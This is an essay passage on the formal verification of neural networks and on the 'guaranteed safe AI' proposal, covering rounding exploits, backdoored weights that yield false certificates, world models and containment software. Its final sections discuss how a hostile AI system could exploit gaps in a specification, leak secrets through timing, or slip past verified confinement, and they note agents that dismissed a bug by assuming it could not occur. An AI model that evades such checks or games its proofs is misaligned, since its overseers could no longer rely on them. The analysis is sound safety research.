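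Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to find inputs that a verifier had wrongly declared safe for an ordinary pretrained network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. One labelled 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Every verifier they tested missed this behaviour in at least some of the networks. Increasing the verifier's precision would not solve the problem, because it would still check a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs.

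A proved verifier can fail in the same way. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified program that certifies robustness with one short calculation. It takes the *margin*, the winning label's lead over another label, and a number L that limits how fast the margin can change. The label is safe if

margin > L × ε

for every other label. If the margin is 3, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label stays the same. The program itself uses exact fractions and makes no rounding errors, but the network it certifies does.

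On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual ε, he found none by searching ordinary images. He then changed the weights, as a dishonest supplier might. The altered network for recognising handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found 24 of those certificates to be false. For the other two networks, he found 204 and 370 false certificates.

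Rounding is a small danger in a network that an honest developer has trained, but a serious one if an attacker can choose the weights. To guard against it, Murray separately calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires a larger margin. He proved the method correct in Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has not been proved correct. The method rejected every certificate that his search had refuted and, on most of the networks he tested, rejected few valid ones.

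Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. The competition used to accept inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so a proof and a counterexample to the same claim could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output violates the specification only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to reject another tool's proof.

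### What has been proved of transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than simple relu networks because they multiply computed values by one another. The two vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with an easier one. The claims to be proved about them let each pixel value change by at most one level. The competition's winner proved 123 of the 200 claims, taking at most 100 seconds on each. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the designers had removed nearly every claim with a known counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

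*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method is meant to show that the model's next word stays the same under any small change to the numbers that represent the text. At one size of change, it succeeded for 20 of 50 samples. The bounds it calculated were sometimes too narrow, so the method doubles them. Tests found no errors after the doubling, but the doubled bounds are not proven to hold, because the factor of two was chosen by testing.

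Another competition benchmark, safeNLP, comes closer to what people want from a chatbot. Its networks detect whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, or is asking for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box around all the resulting points. Each claim is that a small network classifies every point in a box correctly. The winning tool proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and refuted the other 662.

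Neither result transfers directly to sentences. A refuted box contains a misclassified point, but there may be no sentence that corresponds to it. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside a proved box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

Network size may be less of an obstacle than these examples suggest. According to Murray, researchers have recently applied the margin calculation to models with billions of parameters. The calculation still establishes only local robustness, which would not show that a chatbot's answers are true or harmless, however many inputs it covered.

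### The proposal for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed aiming much higher. They want a proof that an AI system will not cause specified kinds of harm in the world, or that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
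- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, in a form that others can check.

As with other formal verification, the guarantee would be conditional, but the model would include part of the outside world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write the proposal, had made a similar case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). ARIA, a British government research agency, started a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach.

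An automatic brake shows what such a proof could look like. Suppose a car travels at v metres per second, the brake reacts after t seconds and then slows the car by a metres per second every second. The car covers v × t metres before the brake acts and v²/(2a) while it slows down. It therefore stops in time if the system detects a stationary obstacle at a distance d of at least

d = v × t + v²/(2a).

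At 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 and a = 8, the distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The proof takes a few lines and covers every speed and reaction time.

### Specifying harm

The brake's specification is simple because it concerns distance, which people can define and measure, and doesn't need to define a pedestrian in pixels. But the proof assumes that the camera's neural network reports every obstacle in time. Checking that assumption requires deciding which images contain an obstacle, so the difficulty has moved from the specification of the whole car to an assumption about one of its parts.

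Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, took the last example as a demand to prove that a piece of DNA is safe for humans. He said this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

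The two sides are discussing different specifications. Existing tools could prove, for a suitable program, that the machine never makes a sequence on the list, because this is a matter of comparing pieces of text. Hatfield-Dodds is right that nobody can now prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, which is a claim about biology. The narrower proof is useful, but it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

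For many of the harms people fear from AI, it is hard to find even a narrow claim that would be useful to prove. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context, so a specification of misinformation would have to cover how viewers will understand a picture as well as the picture itself. People also disagree about when they have been misled.

### Modelling the world

Two benchmarks in the verification competition already have the three-part form on a small scale. In one, a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. A second network, placed in front of it, generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. The verifier can then prove how the steering depends on position. Nine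 tools settled all 60 claims.

The proof covers only images that the second network can generate. Two numbers are unlikely to capture rain on the lens, a parked truck and low sun. In the other benchmark, a network controls a simplified drone, and the world model is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's physics. Two tools settled all 80 claims about the drone's stability, but these results don't show how well the imitation matches a real drone.

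Modellers can allow for what they don't know by making the model more permissive. But if they let other drivers do anything, another car can always swerve into the one being modelled, and no design can be proved safe. If they assume that other drivers stay within certain limits, a proof becomes possible, but its guarantee no longer holds when a real driver breaks those limits. Weather causes the same problem. On ice, the deceleration a might be 2 instead of 8, which raises the stopping distance from 35 metres to 110.

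Critics of the proposal doubt that models of people or other living things could ever be good enough. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, made of two billion atoms. The human body has about 36 trillion cells. By 2024, a brain-mapping project had covered about a millionth of a brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, data for a whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks.

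This objection is decisive against a proof that must predict what a new virus does to a body, but most engineering doesn't need such detail. Omohundro has given the example of bridges, which stand for decades although engineers follow design rules instead of simulating every atom. A formal proof could show that a design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the engineer.

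The bridge argument assumes that the designer wants the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still fails, and a capable AI system could search much harder for one. Omohundro agrees that present engineering practice would not withstand such an opponent. He replies that a proof can cover every action an opponent might take, and that branch and bound can eliminate those actions region by region. But the proof covers only actions in the model. An opponent could still use one that the modellers left out, as Vanhoef did when he broke WPA2 without contradicting either of its proofs.

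### Finding the proof

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing library that about a million developers use, and he likes formal verification. But he argues that the weights of a large model are "completely intractable to reason about", and that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what the tools can usefully verify. He adds that treating the model's floating-point numbers as real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant. The results of 2026 mostly support his view. Researchers can now certify some large models, but only for local robustness, and Murray's method shows that verification can account for rounding.

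Tegmark and Omohundro propose avoiding the problem by using AI systems to write ordinary programs together with proofs, then running those programs. Nobody would need to understand or trust the AI systems, since a small checker can confirm each proof. Designers would choose programs that are easy to verify, as they already choose loops with an obvious variant.

Omohundro also argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safe system has a proof of its safety. This claim is too strong, because the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. A program can be safe when it runs on ordinary whole numbers even if its safety doesn't follow from the axioms. Designing for verification is still good advice, because engineers can discard a design that they can't prove safe.

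This part of the proposal has fared much better than its critics expected. In 2024, they accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought it wouldn't be a major help with serious AI threats until superintelligence, if ever. By 2026, AI agents had proved properties of open-source libraries, the Signal reference software and a small operating system. The critics' main concern was the need to model human bodies or societies, which none of these proofs required.

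### Matching the proof to the machine

A proof about a physical system also has to apply to the particular machine in use. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain faults in the code but did not cover the parachute, the weather or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

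A buyer with the machine in the same room would have to confirm that its circuits match the design and that nobody has added anything. Somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less assurance, because the company could publish a valid proof about one model and answer questions with another. Critics therefore expect any such guarantee to need continual inspection, which AI companies may refuse.

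Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and then erases its secret keys. If a device could still sign messages with its key, that would show that nobody had opened it. Instead of inspecting every machine, people would have to trust one type of sensor, which many experts could test. The sensor is a physical object, so confidence in its reliability depends on experiments, as Fetzer would have insisted.

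A system can also check some of its assumptions while it runs. The car could measure how strongly its brakes grip and drive more slowly when *a* falls below 8. It can't check for conditions that its designers never listed or that its sensors can't detect.

Dolcetti and colleagues describe verification as work that developers do once and repeat only when the model changes. Developers would have to keep repeating it for an AI system that learns as it works or gets new weights every few weeks. Dolcetti and colleagues also warn that researchers usually verify a model on its own, although failures can come from its connections to data and other software.

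Hatfield-Dodds thinks the three-part proposal only moves the problem, because developers must still convince people that the world model is accurate. He would prefer them to put that effort directly into asking what could go wrong. His criticism is strongest where the model is harder to judge than the system itself, as with a simulation of society. It is much weaker for the brake, because anyone can measure braking distances on a wet road, and the proof shows which measurements matter.

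### The AI and the software it writes

A theorem about a piece of software applies to that software regardless of who wrote it. If an AI system wrote it, the theorem gives no information about what the system will write next or what it does when nobody asks for a proof.

The specification also has to rule out more when the author is untrusted. With an honest programmer, it only has to exclude likely mistakes, but a hostile system could look for any harmful behaviour that the specification permits, such as leaking a password through the time a calculation takes. Even the agents that verified xv6, which did not appear hostile, sometimes dealt with a bug by assuming it could not occur.

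Formally verified software can restrict an AI system without any proof about the system's weights. It could, for example, let the system read only certain files, or cut its power at a fixed time. A specification about files and clocks is much easier to write than one for harmless behaviour. The guarantee holds however capable the system is, as long as the proof's assumptions hold and the system can't reach the outside world by another route. But the software doesn't prevent harm through the channels it permits, such as a persuasive lie in an ordinary text message.

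Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He expects explicit programs to remain worse than neural networks at the tasks networks do best, so people will keep using networks for those tasks. He also doubts that AI can remain a mere tool for producing programs. A user can turn the tool into an agent with a short loop that asks it which action to take next, carries out the answer and repeats. Such an agent might use a file manager and a mail program, both proved correct, and still send a confidential file to the wrong person.
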